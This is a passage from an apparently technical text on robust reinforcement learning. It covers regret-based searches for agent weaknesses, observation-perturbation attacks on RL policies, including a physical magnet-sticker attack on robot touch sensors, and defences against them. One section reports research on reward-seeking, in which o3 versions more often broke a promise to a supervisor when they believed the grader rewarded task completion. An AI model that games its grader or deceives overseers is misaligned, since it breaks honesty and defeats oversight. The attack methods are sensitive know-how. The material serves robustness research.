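The method depends on weaker versions of the agent failing in ways similar to the final agent. If the final agent fails in a new way, the predictor has no examples of that failure. When the predictor wrongly rates a dangerous situation as safe, the search rarely tests it, so a limited number of tests will often underestimate the failure rate.

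### Finding mistakes in football positions

A fall is always a failure, but in a competitive game, conceding a goal from a hopeless position may not be a mistake. So a search for mistakes has to compare the policy with something that does better in the same position. The policy's regret is the difference between the best achievable return and its own return.

MADRID, which Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, introduced, uses this idea to find weaknesses in TiZero. TiZero is a policy that controls a team in a simulated 11-a-side football game, after 45 days of large-scale training. The best possible play is unknown, so MADRID measures TiZero against 51 reference policies, consisting of 48 versions saved during TiZero's training and three simple bots supplied with the game. For a given starting position, it estimates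 regret as

$$V(\text{reference}, \text{TiZero}) - V(\text{TiZero}, \text{TiZero}),$$

where $V(A,B)$ is the average result for team $A$ against team $B$, counting 1 for a goal scored, −1 for a goal conceded and 0 for neither. The true regret is at least this large, apart from sampling error, because the best possible team would do at least as well as the reference.

MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells and assigns each starting position to the cell containing the ball. It stores one position per cell for each reference policy, or 8,160 in all. It repeatedly picks a stored position, shifts the players and the ball slightly at random, and estimates the new position's regret from four repetitions. The new position replaces the one stored for its cell if it has higher regret. Because each position is compared only with others in the same cell, the search finds many different weaknesses rather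 than variations on one.

TiZero was stronger than the reference policies when play started from random positions, but from the positions that MADRID found, the reference policies scored against it within 128 steps about 70% of the time (a full match lasts 3,000 steps). TiZero passed to team-mates who were clearly offside and shot into its own goal. Its defenders always sprinted and tried to block opponents instead of tackling, so a slow-moving attacker could walk past three of them and score.

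These positions probably overstate how often TiZero would fail in a match. Four repetitions give a noisy estimate, and MADRID keeps the positions with the highest estimates, so it may have kept some by chance. The search also moves players freely, so some positions may never arise in real play. Even so, offside passes and own goals are mistakes in any position.

### Training where regret is high

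Once a search has found hard situations, a developer can train on them. Uesato and colleagues had trained their driving agents on tracks with sharper turns than the test tracks, which cut the failure rate roughly 20-fold. They designed those harder tracks by hand. Unsupervised environment design automates the choice:

1. The designer leaves some features of the environment open, such as the positions of walls. Each complete setting of these features is a level, $\theta$.
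2. A generator proposes levels, either at random, by altering earlier ones, or with a policy of its own.
3. The learner plays each level, and the method estimates its regret there.
4. The learner trains on the levels with high regret.
5. As it improves on these, their regret falls and other levels take their place.

The aim is a policy whose largest regret over all levels is as small as possible:

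$$\min_\pi \max_\theta \big[V^\theta(\pi^*_\theta) - V^\theta(\pi)\big],$$

where $V^\theta(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ and $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best policy for that level. Researchers call this objective minimax regret.

Training on the levels where the learner's return is lowest can fail, although it seems simpler. For example, suppose there are two mazes, and only one can be solved. Reaching the goal earns 1, and the learner currently reaches it in 40% of its attempts at the solvable maze.

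| Maze | Best possible return | Learner's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wall seals off the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A long path leads to the goal | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A generator that minimises the learner's return picks the sealed maze, where there is nothing to learn. Every policy has a worst-case return of 0 over the two mazes, so worst-case return cannot distinguish good policies from bad ones. A generator that maximises regret picks the solvable maze. Once the learner succeeds there 95% of the time, the regret falls to 0.05, and a harder solvable maze becomes the better choice.

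Choosing training levels by regret can also fail, because the learner cannot always reduce its regret. Suppose two levels look identical to the learner, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the learner gets one attempt. Whatever the learner does, its regret averages at least 0.5 over the two levels. The generator may keep choosing them over a level where the learner has a regret of 0.3 that it could reduce.

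The best possible return is also usually unknown. One early method, PAIRED, trains a second agent on the same levels and estimates regret as the difference between the two agents' returns. If the second agent can't solve a level either, the estimate is near zero, even when a solution exists.

In games, how hard a level is also depends on the opponent. Suppose a learner's regret against opponent A is 0.5 on level 1 and 0.4 on level 2, and against opponent B it is 0 on level 1 and 0.8 on level 2. On average, A is the harder opponent and level 2 is the harder level, but the regret against A on level 2 is only 0.4. The most useful training pair is B on level 2, where the regret is 0.8.

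The doctoral thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) presents MAESTRO, a method that searches for such pairs of opponents and levels. It maintains a population of opponents, stores high-regret levels separately for each, and trains the learner on the resulting pairs. Samvelyan tried it on a two-player laser-tag game and a two-car racing game. As training went on, the laser-tag levels gained more walls and the racetracks more sharp turns. The comparison with six other methods used laser-tag levels designed by people and Formula 1 circuits, none of which had appeared in training. Samvelyan reports that this kind of curriculum makes agents progressively more robust and more general.

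The thesis also adapts MADRID's search to language models, using it to look for prompts that lead Llama 2-chat 7B to give unsafe answers. After training on data from the search, the model was much less vulnerable to a fresh run of the same search. A fresh run is a better test than replaying the old prompts, although other kinds of search might still find weaknesses.

### When variety may favour the wrong strategy

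Varied training levels corrected the CoinRun agents' behavior because the coin was no longer always at the right-hand end. But variety cannot distinguish between two goals that earn the same reward in every environment. A language model trained by reinforcement learning is also a policy, with the text so far as its observation and the next piece of text as its action. During training, a program called a grader scores its answers. If the model learns to work out which answers the grader will score highly and gives those, it will score well however varied the environments are, including in those where the grader is wrong.

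*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. Reward-seeking differs from exploiting a flawed reward. The circling boat exploited its reward without having any concept of reward, while a reward-seeking model may behave exactly as intended because it expects a grader to catch cheating (Meinke, 2026, *Alex Meinke's Shortform*).

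Ordinary tests cannot distinguish a reward-seeking model from one that does what its developers want when the grader rewards that too. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a model on invented documents to give them different beliefs. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The second copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needs that tool to finish.

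They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believes grader rewards finishing | Believes grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly followed the grader rather than users, leadership or the law as training continued, while their choices between the other three changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, but the results were mixed on the other two.

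These experiments compare stages of one training run rather than runs with different amounts of variety. *Physics of RL* studies variety directly with a toy mathematical model. In this model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out very rare, which leads to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help test arguments like this.

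The hypothesis about variety is plausible because adding environments reduces the practice that a habit gets if it works in only one of them. If 10,000 training episodes are split evenly across ten environments, such a habit gets 1,000 episodes of practice. With 1,000 environments, it gets ten. A strategy that works everywhere can get practice in all 10,000 episodes in both cases. But honest general skills, such as reading the instructions carefully, have the same advantage, so variety alone does not determine which general strategy the policy learns.

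The effect may also not occur in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate Højmark and colleagues' results on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

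## Attacks that alter what the policy observes

Suppose a delivery robot steers by GPS and someone shifts its reading by two metres. The robot's true position is unchanged, but it acts as if it were somewhere else and may drive into a wall. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2020) introduced the standard model of this situation, the state-adversarial MDP. In each state $s$, the attacker picks a false observation $\nu(s)$ from a permitted set $B(s)$. The policy draws its action from $\pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s))$, but the reward and the next state depend on that action and the true state $s$. Usually $B(s)$ contains every observation within the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ of $s$.

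The attacker can only induce actions that the policy would take on some observation in $B(s)$, so a policy that responds identically to all of those observations is immune. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, describe the attack as replacing one policy with another, because the attacked policy does in $s$ what the original would do in $\nu(s)$.

Partially observable MDPs also have imperfect observations, but their errors follow fixed probabilities. Rain on a camera lens doesn't get worse when a clear image matters most, whereas an attacker can choose those moments. In a robust MDP, the policy observes the true state, but the transition probabilities are uncertain. An opponent in a game changes the true state, not just the policy's observation of it.

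### A task where the best policy earns nothing

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the model with three states arranged in a ring. In each state the policy can stay or move on to the next. It earns 1 point for moving out of state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.99, earning a point at every step is worth $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. The attacker may show the policy any of the three states at any time.

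Without an attacker, the best policy moves in state 1 and stays in the other two. The attacker makes every action wrong by showing state 2 when the true state is 1, so that the policy stays, and state 1 when the true state is 2 or 3, so that it moves.

| Policy | Value from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally optimal, no attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Normally optimal, attacked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
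| Always stay, attacked | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move, attacked | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Move with probability 50%, attacked | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Move with probability 10%, attacked | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Move with probability 5%, attacked | 59.3 | 70.3 | 65.3 |

The first five rows are from Zhang and colleagues, and the last two follow from the same rules. The policies in the last five rows ignore what they observe, so the attack has no effect on them.

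In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one, but that isn't true in this example. A deterministic policy that moves on some observations and stays on others earns 0, because the attacker can always make it take the wrong action. The only other deterministic policies are "always stay" and "always move", and neither does as well as the coin-flip policy in all three states.

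The example also has no policy that is best in every state. To earn 100 from states 2 and 3, a policy must stay there whatever it observes, including when the attacker shows it state 1. But such a policy also stays in state 1, where it earns nothing. The last two rows show a milder version of this conflict. Lowering the probability of moving from 10% to 5% helps in states 2 and 3 but hurts in state 1.

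This means there may be no "most robust policy" until the designer of a defence decides how much each starting state matters. Searching only deterministic policies can also miss better ones.

Both results concern policies that respond only to the current observation. A year later, the same group showed that memory can help. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), Zhang, Chen and colleagues calculated an optimal policy, without a neural network, for a small grid with a target and several traps. An attacker who could only shift the observed position to a neighbouring cell repeatedly made this policy walk into a trap. A planner with eight internal memory states earned close to the full reward under the same attack.

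However, that attacker was fixed, so the policy's task was an ordinary partially observable MDP. An attacker that adapts to the new policy might do better. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) treats the problem as a game between policy and attacker and gives the first algorithm for computing approximate equilibria when policies may depend on the history.

### The best attack as a reinforcement learning problem

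Finding the best attack on a fixed policy is much easier than finding the best policy. Zhang and colleagues prove that here, as in games against a fixed victim, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP, in which:

- the state is the true state $s$;
- the action is the choice of a false observation from $B(s)$;
- the reward is the victim's reward with its sign reversed;
- the transitions combine the victim's response with the environment's.

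Since every ordinary finite MDP has an optimal deterministic policy, a best attack always exists and needs no randomness. The victim's value under that attack, $\tilde V$, satisfies a Bellman equation with a minimum over observations:

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big].$$

To solve the equation, one can start from any guess for $\tilde V$ and repeatedly replace it with the right-hand side. This operation is a contraction, so each pass over the states multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, about 460 passes are enough to reduce the error to 1% of its starting size. Each pass must cover every state and every permitted observation, which is feasible for a small grid but not for screen images.

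Zhang and colleagues also bound the damage in terms of how much the policy's response varies within $B(s)$:

$$\max_s \big[V_\pi(s) - \tilde V(s)\big] \le \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big).$$

Here $D_{TV}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of actions. The constant is $\alpha = 2\big[1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2\big]R_{\max}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible absolute reward. This bound is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is 19,802, although no attack can reduce the return by more than 100. The bound is therefore informative only if a false observation shifts the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point. Its practical use is to justify smoothness penalties.

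### One-step gradient attacks

The earliest attacks on trained policies ignored the future altogether and treated each observation as a separate image to be misread. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, came from research on image classifiers. It treats the network as a weighted sum of its inputs near the current input $x$, and changes every input by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises a loss $J$:

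$$\hat x = x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied this to policies with parameters $\theta$. They assumed that the policy's most probable action is the right one. The loss $J$ is low when the action probabilities $y$ are concentrated on that action, so raising $J$ makes the policy less likely to take it. A DQN policy is deterministic, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. They therefore converted its value estimates into probabilities, but only for the attack calculation.

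*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* tested attacks on policies for four Atari games (*Chopper Command*, *Pong*, *Seaquest* and *Space Invaders*), trained with DQN and two policy gradient methods, TRPO (the predecessor of PPO) and A3C. All were vulnerable, and DQN policies tended to be the most vulnerable. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by 0.001 cut the return by half or more in many cases. An 8-bit image stores brightness in steps of about 0.004, so saving the altered frame in that format would erase the change.

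Huang and colleagues also concentrated the same total change on a few pixels instead of spreading it over all of them. This usually did the most damage, though a person could see the altered pixels. In *Pong*, the calculated change added a fake ball below the real one.

They then calculated attacks on one policy and used them on another. Attacks were weaker when the attacker knew less about the victim, but in most games they still lowered returns significantly when the two policies were trained with different algorithms. The few-pixel attacks lost almost none of their effect.

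### Attacks at chosen moments

In *Pong*, a wrong move matters when the ball is about to reach the paddle and hardly at all when it is at the other end of the screen. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the victim's own preferences to tell these moments apart. Their attacker calculates

$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s)$$

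and attacks only when $c(s)$ exceeds a threshold. A large gap suggests that the choice of action matters, while near-equal probabilities suggest that it doesn't. When it attacks, it looks for a small change that makes the victim take its least preferred action. Across five Atari games, attacking a quarter of the steps on average did as much damage as attacking all of them. Fewer altered frames also give a detector less to find.

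The method assumes that the victim policy is more confident when its choice of action matters more. If the policy were confident in unimportant situations, the attacker would waste attacks on them.

Lin and colleagues also built an "enchanting attack", which steers the victim to a particular state. The attacker trains a network to predict future frames and uses it to estimate where different sequences of actions would lead. The attacker then picks the sequence that ends closest to the target, alters the observation so that the victim takes the first action, and plans again from the resulting state. For targets less than 40 steps ahead, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in *Seaquest* and *Chopper Command*, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were less accurate. The targets were states that random actions had reached, so the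 experiment did not measure how often an attacker could steer a policy into a specific disaster.

### Attacks that aim for the most harmful action

Robot policies output continuous commands, so there is no single least preferred action for an attacker to target. The maximal action difference attack of Zhang and colleagues instead picks the permitted observation that most changes the policy's distribution of actions. If the policy adds random noise to a main command, the attack shifts the main command as far as possible relative to the size of the noise. The attack requires access only to the policy, but the largest change in action is not always the most harmful.

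To find a harmful action, the attacker needs to know the value of each action. Earlier attacks used the value estimates the victim learned in training, but these may be inaccurate. PPO also learns only the value of states, which can mislead an attacker because an observation that looks like a bad state does not necessarily trigger a bad action in the true state.

Robust Sarsa, the other attack in the 2020 paper, learns new action values by watching the fixed victim. It uses an older learning rule, Sarsa, which moves $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the victim's next action. The attack also penalizes sharp changes in $Q$ between similar actions, because these are often errors that would misdirect the attack. It then adjusts the false observation $\hat s$ in small steps to lower $Q(s, \pi(\hat s))$, the value of the victim's response in the true state.

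The choice of attack can greatly change how robust a policy seems. One PPO policy for a two-legged walker earned 4,620 points without an attack. Its score fell only to 4,589 when the attacker used the value estimates from training and to 4,469 under the maximal action difference attack, but it fell to 914 under the Robust Sarsa attack.

### Attackers that learn

Robust Sarsa can miss the most damaging attack even when its $Q$ values are exact, because $Q$ measures the return when the victim acts on true observations from the next step onwards, whereas the attacker can keep falsifying them. Suppose a false observation can make a robot either brake, which loses 5 points, or step onto a ledge, which loses 1 point if nobody interferes again. Robust Sarsa makes the robot brake. An attacker that plans ahead makes it step onto the ledge, because one more false observation then sends it over the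 edge and loses 100 points.

SA-RL (Zhang et al., 2021) solves the attacker's MDP with reinforcement learning, so it accounts for the later effects of each change. A second network takes the true state as input and outputs a change to each reading, which the method clips to the budget. PPO trains this network to minimize the victim's reward. The attacker must be able to run the victim many times but does not need its weights or gradients.

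Learning the attack directly becomes very hard when the observation is an image. An Atari input made of four frames of 84 by 84 pixels contains 28,224 numbers, and the attacker has to choose a change for every one of them at each step. But the victim has at most 18 actions. The attack of Sun and colleagues, PA-AD, uses this difference to split the work:

1. A learned "director" looks at the true state and picks the action that it wants the victim to take.
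2. An "actor", which is an ordinary gradient search and does not learn, looks for the permitted observation that most favours that action over the others.
3. The victim acts on this observation, and the director learns from the negated reward.

The director chooses among 18 options per step, and the gradient search finds a way to fool the network. If the victim's policy is stochastic, the director instead picks a direction in which to shift its action probabilities, and the actor pushes them as far as the budget allows. Sun and colleagues prove that a perfect director with a perfect actor produces an optimal attack, though in practice both are approximate. Unlike SA-RL, PA-AD needs the victim's weights.

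The table shows the average return of ordinary PPO policies on four simulated robots in experiments by Sun and colleagues. The attacker could change each rescaled sensor reading by between 0.05 and 0.15, depending on the robot.

| Attack | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,167 | 4,472 | 7,117 | 5,687 |
| Random noise | 2,101 | 3,007 | 5,486 | 5,261 |
| Maximal action difference | 1,410 | 2,869 | 1,836 | 1,759 |
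| Robust Sarsa | 794 | 1,336 | 489 | 268 |
| SA-RL | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| PA-AD | 160 | 804 | −356 | −2,580 |

Robust Sarsa mostly made the cheetah and the ant stop moving, while SA-RL made them run backwards. PA-AD was much more effective than SA-RL on the ant, which has 111 sensor readings, but less effective on the cheetah, which has 17. Estimating worst-case return therefore takes more than one attack, and may take more than one run of each. For both Robust Sarsa and SA-RL, the 2021 paper reports the lowest return found across different training settings.

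The gap was larger on images. In *Pong*, with a budget of 0.0002 per pixel, SA-RL did not learn a useful attack in the training time allowed, and a DQN policy that normally won every point still won almost all of them. With the same budget, a one-step gradient attack lowered the policy's average score from 21 to −10, and PA-AD lowered it to −21, the lowest possible. But planning added little in *Seaquest*, where PA-AD left a DQN policy with 2,304 points and an improved gradient attack left it with 2,337.

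### Who can alter a sensor reading

These attackers know the true state at every step, calculate a new change each time, and insert it between the sensor and the policy. The *Pong* budget of 0.0002 is about a twentieth of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, so no camera could capture it from an altered scene. An attacker would have to change the numbers inside the victim's computer, and someone with that access could often change the motor commands instead. The results are best read as measurements of a policy's sensitivity and as a worst case for sensor error.

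An attacker outside the machine has to change the physical world, and such changes rarely keep every pixel within a small limit $\varepsilon$. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) explicitly excludes attacks that alter the meaning of an image, including those made by diffusion models (a kind of image generator), because they exceed this limit. A policy that withstands every change within $\varepsilon$ may still fail when someone paints a false line on a road.

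Outsiders can still falsify the readings of real sensors. Researchers have used sound to make the accelerometers in drones output chosen values, and false echoes to hide obstacles from a car's ultrasonic sensors. These attacks usually need a powered device near the target, but *PhantomTac* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that needs only a sticker.

Attacks can target the magnetic touch sensors that some robots have in their grippers and hands. Each sensor contains a small magnet in a soft layer above several magnetic field detectors. Pressure moves the magnet, and the sensor converts the change in the field into a force reading. To remove interference from nearby electronics, some designs subtract the readings of neighbouring detectors, which cancels any field that is about equally strong at all of them. The field of a tiny magnet very close to the sensor varies sharply from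 one detector to the next, so the subtraction doesn't cancel it.

The attacker buys a sensor of the same model as the robot's, measures how it responds to magnets in different positions, and works out a layout that produces the desired false force. The magnets are half a millimetre thick, so the attacker can hide them under an ordinary label on an object and leave. One magnet 3 mm across can add about 4.2 newtons to the reading. The robot arm in the tests was meant to grip with 1.3 to 2 newtons.

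When the tag added force, the arm registered a firm grip too early and dropped the carton. With the magnet's polarity reversed, the arm kept squeezing until it crushed the carton. A Unitree G1 humanoid pushed over a vase instead of stopping on contact. In tests with 20 attempts at each position, the added-force attack on the arm succeeded more than 95% of the time as long as the grip was within 8 mm of the intended spot.

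Neither controller was trained with reinforcement learning. Both robots followed preset paths. The arm tightened its grip below one force threshold and loosened it above another, and the humanoid stopped when the force stayed above a threshold for several readings in a row. PhantomTac therefore shows that an outsider can feed a robot false observations, but not that a learned policy would fail in the same way. A policy that also used joint positions or a camera might detect that they conflict with the false touch readings, or it might have learned to rely on touch above everything else. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the controller accept a reported contact only if the motor current or joint torque also changes, but they did not test this defence.

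## Training policies to withstand altered observations

Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that attacking a policy's observations during training, the obvious way to teach it to withstand false ones, can ruin the policy. An ordinary PPO policy for the one-legged Hopper robot earned 3,168 points without an attack and 734 under the strongest of their attacks. A policy attacked on half of its training steps earned 174 points without an attack and 42 under attack, and one attacked on every step earned 6 and 4. In *Pong*, a DQN policy trained with attacks on half the frames averaged 10 points without an attack, compared with 21 for an ordinary DQN policy, and it still lost every point under attack.

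Attacks during training can make rewards less informative. A robot that can't yet walk and also receives false readings will fall whatever it does, so its rewards barely distinguish better actions from worse ones. A false observation can also make two states look alike when they need different actions.

The training attacks were also weak, because they relied on PPO's value estimates for states, which are a poor guide to harmful actions. Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested a Hopper policy trained against another attacker of this kind. It kept most of its normal score (2,755) but fell to 291 under the strongest attack, below the 636 scored by a policy with no defence.

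### A limit on the damage

Many of the better defences rely on the bound from the previous section, which limits the loss under attack according to how much false observations can change the policy's action probabilities. To derive it, suppose no permitted false observation changes these probabilities by more than $\delta$ in total variation distance. Suppose also that two copies of the policy start from the same state, one under attack, with their random choices matched so that they choose the same action as often as possible.

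1. While the copies are in the same state, they pick different actions with probability at most $\delta$ per step.
2. The probability that they have differed at least once by step $t$, counting from 0, is therefore at most $(t+1)\delta$.
3. Until they differ, they earn the same rewards. Afterwards, their rewards can differ by at most $2R_{\max}$ per step, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible absolute reward.

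Adding up the discounted differences gives

$$V_\pi(s) - \tilde V(s) \le \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (t+1)\,\delta \cdot 2R_{\max} = \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\delta.$$

The 2020 paper had a slightly smaller constant, $2[1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]R_{\max}$. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, traced the difference to a missing factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in one term of the 2020 proof. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, the correction raises the constant only from 19,802 to 20,000.

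With a smaller discount factor, the original inequality can fail. Suppose a policy earns 1 point per step until it makes a mistake, then loses 1 point per step forever. With $\gamma = 0.5$, an attack that causes a mistake with 1% probability at each step lowers the expected discounted return by 0.079 points. The original formula gives an upper bound of 0.06 on this loss, and the corrected one gives 0.08.

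### Interval bounds on a network's output

To use this bound in training, a program has to work out how far a false observation could move the policy's output. Since it can't try every permitted observation, it calculates limits that the output will never cross.

Suppose a neuron computes $h = \max(0,\ 2x_1 - 3x_2)$ from two sensor readings, $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.2$, so its output is 0.4. If an attacker can shift each reading by up to 0.1, then $x_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3. The weighted sum is lowest at $2(0.4) - 3(0.3) = -0.1$ and highest at $2(0.6) - 3(0.1) = 0.9$, so $h$ must lie between 0 and 0.9.

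For a whole network, the program repeats this layer by layer, using each layer's intervals as the inputs to the next. The intervals tend to become too wide because the calculation treats neurons as independent even when they share inputs. For example, if a later neuron subtracts one copy of $h$ from another, the result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.9 to 0.9. Tighter methods, such as CROWN, keep track of how each neuron depends on the original inputs. Both approaches give limits that cover every possible output but are wider than necessary, so training may penalise a policy for changes that no attacker could cause.

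### Three penalties

SA-Reg, the defence in the 2020 paper, penalises the policy for any change of action that an attacker could cause. A PPO policy for a robot typically outputs a main command $\mu_i(s)$ for each motor $i$ and adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_i$. SA-Reg adds this penalty to the training loss:

$$\kappa \sum_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{\big(\mu_i(\hat s) - \mu_i(s)\big)^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

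The weight $\kappa$ sets how much robustness counts relative to reward. The inner sum multiplied by one half is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two action distributions. The total variation distance is at most the square root of half this divergence, so a small penalty also means a small $\delta$ in the states that training visits. Suppose the neuron above were a motor command with $\sigma = 0.5$. The end of its interval furthest from 0.4 would be 0.9, so the penalty would be $\frac{1}{2}(0.5/0.5)^2 = 0.5$ before multiplying by $\kappa$. For DQN, the penalty instead discourages action values that rank another action above the normal best one under any false observation.

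In the 2020 tests, SA-Reg raised the lowest score under attack on Hopper from 734 to between 1,224 and 1,403, depending on how the program estimated the maximum in the penalty. On a simulated humanoid, it raised the lowest score from 884 to at least 4,690 and also improved the normal score. But making a policy less sensitive can also lower its normal score. In the 2021 tests, a HalfCheetah policy trained with SA-Reg had a normal score of 3,632, about half the 7,117 of ordinary PPO.

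SA-Reg penalises harmless changes of action as much as harmful ones. RADIAL, which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2021, takes the value of actions into account. For each action in the training data, it calculates the worst probability that an attacker could give it, which is the lowest if the action was better than average and the highest if it was worse. The PPO objective then uses this probability instead of the real one. Suppose the policy takes an action with probability 0.5, which false observations could move anywhere between 0.2 and 0.7. RADIAL uses 0.2 if the action has a positive advantage and 0.7 if it has a negative one. Training on these probabilities teaches the policy to make it harder for an attacker to suppress good actions or provoke bad ones.

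The advantages in this calculation come from ordinary play, so they don't reflect later attacks. Recall the robot that loses 1 point by stepping onto a ledge and 100 if another false observation sends it over the edge. RADIAL can treat the step as a small mistake. WocaR-RL (2022) tries to account for the fall by training a second network, $Q_{wc}$, to estimate returns under continued attack. Its target is

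$$r + \gamma \min_{\hat a \in A_{adv}(s')} Q_{wc}(s', \hat a),$$

where $A_{adv}(s')$ is the set of actions that an attacker could induce in the next state, which the program estimates from interval bounds. Training then favours actions with high worst-case values. WocaR-RL needs no attacker and no extra practice, but it does depend on the second network being accurate. The published method also includes an SA-Reg penalty, with more weight on states where a bad action would do the most damage.

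### Training with a learned attacker

A policy can have a weakness that smoothness doesn't fix. The agent that kept walking into traps on the small grid in the previous section had no neural network to make smoother. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues therefore went back to training under attack, but with a stronger attacker that learns alongside the policy. Their method, ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), repeats two steps:

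1. Hold the policy fixed and train the attacker with PPO to reduce the policy's reward.
2. Hold the attacker fixed and train the policy with PPO on the false observations.

Zhang and colleagues also tried giving the policy a memory, using a recurrent network called an LSTM, so that it could compare each observation with earlier ones. The table shows each policy's lowest score against six types of attack, which included hundreds of separate attackers. For each method, they trained 21 policies and reported the one with median robustness.

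| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| SA-Reg | 1,076 | 2,908 | 3,028 | 2,511 |
| ATLA | 976 | 2,213 | 2,170 | 33 |
| ATLA, memory | 1,224 | 3,219 | 2,485 | 716 |
| ATLA, memory, SA-Reg | 1,772 | 3,239 | 4,806 | 3,765 |

Without memory, ATLA did worse than SA-Reg on all four robots, although the paper's text describes it as better on Hopper and Walker2d. Adding memory to ATLA raised the lowest score on every robot. Memory helped less without ATLA. It raised the lowest score of ordinary PPO policies on three robots (to 784 on Hopper, 1,259 on Walker2d and −513 on Ant) but lowered it to −886 on HalfCheetah. Combining ATLA with SA-Reg did best on every robot, which fits the idea that the two methods fix different weaknesses.

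ATLA did especially badly on the Ant, whose many sensor readings give the attacker a lot to learn. PA-ATLA instead uses the PA-AD attack, in which the attacker learns only which action to provoke. Both methods need extra practice runs to train the attacker.

### Keeping the task possible

An attacker strong enough to be useful for training in one state may make the task impossible in another. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. False readings that are good practice in an open field may prevent the policy from crossing the bridge, and if there is no other route, the policy learns nothing from them.

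*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* therefore limits the attacker by how much reward remains achievable. For every state and action, a policy adapted to the attack must still be able to earn

$$Q_{worst} + \alpha\,(Q_{normal} - Q_{worst}),$$

where $Q_{normal}$ is the best possible return without an attack and $Q_{worst}$ is the best possible return under the strongest attack. If these are 100 and 0, then $\alpha = 0.6$ means that 60 points must remain achievable. A higher $\alpha$ also makes the policy less willing to give up normal reward for safety. With $\alpha = 0.6$, a detour that costs 10 points in normal conditions becomes worthwhile only if it improves the worst case by more than about 15.

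The true values are unknown, so the method trains networks to predict a reference policy's return under attacks of different sizes. The reference policy is a slowly updated copy of the policy being trained. At each step, the method estimates the largest attack that preserves enough reward, then draws a random attack size based on that estimate.

The experiments fine-tuned a HalfCheetah policy that had already learned to run. Policies trained against a single attack size did well against that size but poorly against much smaller or larger ones. Training with random sizes gave broader robustness, but the adaptive method with $\alpha = 0.6$ earned more reward at every attack size tested and also without an attack. These results are promising, but they come from one robot, with three training runs per setting. The main tests used a one-step gradient attack rather than an attacker that learns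 to plan ahead.

### Learning the weight of the penalty

Choosing the penalty weight $\kappa$ normally takes trial and error. The 2026 paper by Andam and colleagues proposes RaC (robustness as a constraint), in which the designer instead states how much loss is acceptable, such as 20% of the current return. The weight becomes a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which rises when the estimated loss is above the limit and falls when it is below:

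$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \nu\,(C - \Delta)\big).$$

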